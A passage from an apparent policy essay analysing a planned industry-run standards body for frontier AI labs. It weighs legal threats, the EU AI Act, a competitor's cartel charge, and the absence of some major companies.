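The labs argue that they need common tests, that these tests require the industry's money and staff, and that national rules should follow. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company would slow down, and asked for national and global standards for frontier AI. This is a stronger position than most industries took in the earlier cases, though labs risk little by calling for standards while the government is unwilling to impose them.

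Trump's defence of self-policing relies on the companies' expertise. He told reporters that the models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. Their complexity is a reason to use the labs' knowledge in writing the rules, as Ogus argues about other trades. It is a weaker argument against outside checks, since the agreement Trump had just signed depends on external auditors.

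The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has favoured a voluntary approach but not every version of it. In October its policy analyst Juan Londoño welcomed the Joint Commitment as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions open (Londoño (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). He had been much harsher about the early-access framework that Trump ordered in June. A group led by the National Security Agency was to draw up the framework, which was to cover up to 30 days before a model's release (De Mooy (2026), *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government did not publish it, and Londoño complained that it overlooked what the regulation was meant to achieve (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*).

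Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, also opposes a regulator under the White House's control, but wants more than promises from AI companies. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis 2026), he argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent bodies to set standards and audit them. Independence from the White House is attractive because a president who controlled releases could favour friendly companies. But a standards body also needs to be independent of the labs that pay for it, and the reported plan does not yet explain how it would be.

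Other critics think self-regulation is not enough, however independent the auditors are. Bill Gates said so in September. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Thomas agrees about the race but is less confident about liability, because a lab that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

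### How strong the threat is

A code is more valuable to a lab the more it reduces the chance of something the lab fears. Several governments and courts could act against the labs, and a standards body would affect some of these threats much more than others. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Threat | Likelihood | Cost to a lab | Timing | Could a standards body reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
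| New federal law | Low while Trump opposes one | Possibly high | Perhaps not before 2029 | Yes |
| State laws | Some passed; more possible | Moderate so far | Already begun | Partly |
| Lawsuits under existing law | Already filed | Hard to predict | Already begun | Partly |
| EU AI Act | In force | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Already begun | No |

Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation after the September meeting and that Congress was deadlocked. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. He could change his mind before then, particularly after a disaster, and the Joint Commitment's text leaves that possibility open.

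If a federal law would cost a lab $1 billion, and the Standards Authority would cut the law's chance of passing from 10% to 5%, membership would be worth $50 million to the lab. This would easily cover a share of the cost of a testing body, but it would not make up for a delay that lost the lab $200 million in sales. A threat this weak can therefore justify publishing standards and hiring auditors, but not holding back a profitable model.

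A federal law might also benefit the labs. In June a frontier developer's blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, proposed to write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The developer evidently fears regulation itself less than 50 different versions of it, and film studios felt much the same about state censors.

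The same three state laws are harder to dismiss as a threat, because they are recent or pending and their named sponsors are still pressing the issue. An industry body cannot make a state repeal a law, but it might persuade the next legislature to copy the industry's standards instead of writing its own. The pressure is fairly narrow for now. Duball notes that most state lawmakers are working on chatbots and automated decisions, which affect frontier developers less directly than a rule on releasing models would.

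California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A class action under the state's computer fraud law was already in progress. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale.

Like the British internet providers in 1996, a lab can't free-ride on its rivals' caution when a court is examining its own conduct. Following a recognised standard might help it show that it took reasonable care. The standard could also hurt a careless member, because a lawyer could show the court exactly which promise it had broken. A vague standard would reduce that risk, so the labs have a reason to keep theirs vague.

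Federal agencies also have some power without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might bring a case against a lab that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, but Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

**European law.** The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. An American standards body can't forestall this law, because it has already passed, so p0 and p1 are both 1 in the condition for joining a code. The law does make a common American standard cheaper for labs that sell in Europe, because they already have to do some of the same testing and paperwork. Thomas adds that the EU leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies made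 up mostly of industry participants, so the labs' standards could eventually influence European ones.

Britain puts less pressure on the labs. The government's AI Security Institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for frontier developers, and offers to help them work out good practice (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

Fear of an American law therefore explains the authority less well than the threat of prosecution explains the Internet Watch Foundation. The labs were discussing the authority when a hostile federal law looked unlikely, and they had wanted the government involved. The agent incidents, the lawsuits and the wish to stop racing one another probably mattered at least as much as that fear. If so, a shift of opinion in Congress might not end the project. But the labs' commitment is untested, because no announced rule has yet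 required any of them to give up a profitable release.

### The cartel charge

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported. Gomez competes with these labs and has an interest in making the charge, but Hydrolevel could have asked the same questions about the boiler code.

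Thomas expects less trouble of this kind in AI than among small brokers. Frontier models already require billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so compliance costs add little to the barrier to entry. Thresholds would exempt smaller companies, the supervising agency could reject a rule that hurt competition, and newcomers and their investors could object during public comment.

The point about cost is right for the largest models. Tests costing $50 million would add 1% to the cost of a $5 billion model but 25% to the cost of a $200 million one, so whether a small developer faces that burden depends on where the thresholds are set. If a cheap model can be dangerous, a high threshold would leave it untested, and a low one would burden the companies Gomez is worried about.

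A rule can also exclude a rival without charging it any fees. A ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it on their own computers, might destroy a business built on open models, much as the Comics Code ended EC's horror comics. There may be good safety reasons for such a ban, but companies that sell access to closed models would gain from it, so they shouldn't decide the question alone.

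Thomas's other two safeguards depend on a law. The planned Standards Authority has no supervising agency that could reject its rules, and nothing reported so far commits it to seeking public comment. His reply to the cartel charge, though a good defence of the body he proposes, is therefore a much weaker defence of the one the labs are planning.

The lack of supervision also leaves the authority more exposed to antitrust law. Congress gave FINRA a legal structure in which rivals can agree on standards of conduct, while three AI companies that jointly delayed releases or blacklisted a competitor would have no such protection. The FTC chairman's place on the task force may reassure them for now, but a developer they had shut out could still sue for damages, and a later administration might take a different view. The safest course for the authority is to publish standards and let each lab, customer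 and insurer decide separately how to respond, but this would leave it with little power over a member that broke its rules.

### Companies that stay out

Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House commitment but were not among the three companies planning the authority. Amazon and Microsoft, two members of the Frontier Model Forum, were in neither group. If the authority required three months of testing before a release, Meta could release its next model while the founders were still waiting. The founders might accept a short wait, but each additional month would give them more reason to relax the rule.

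The White House commitment may make it harder to recruit these companies. Meta can say that it already has controls, an auditor and a board committee, all with the president's approval. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also signed ten principles for responsible AI in December, after a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Weak official guidelines had a similar effect on makers of artificial DNA, who largely gave up work on stricter standards of their own.
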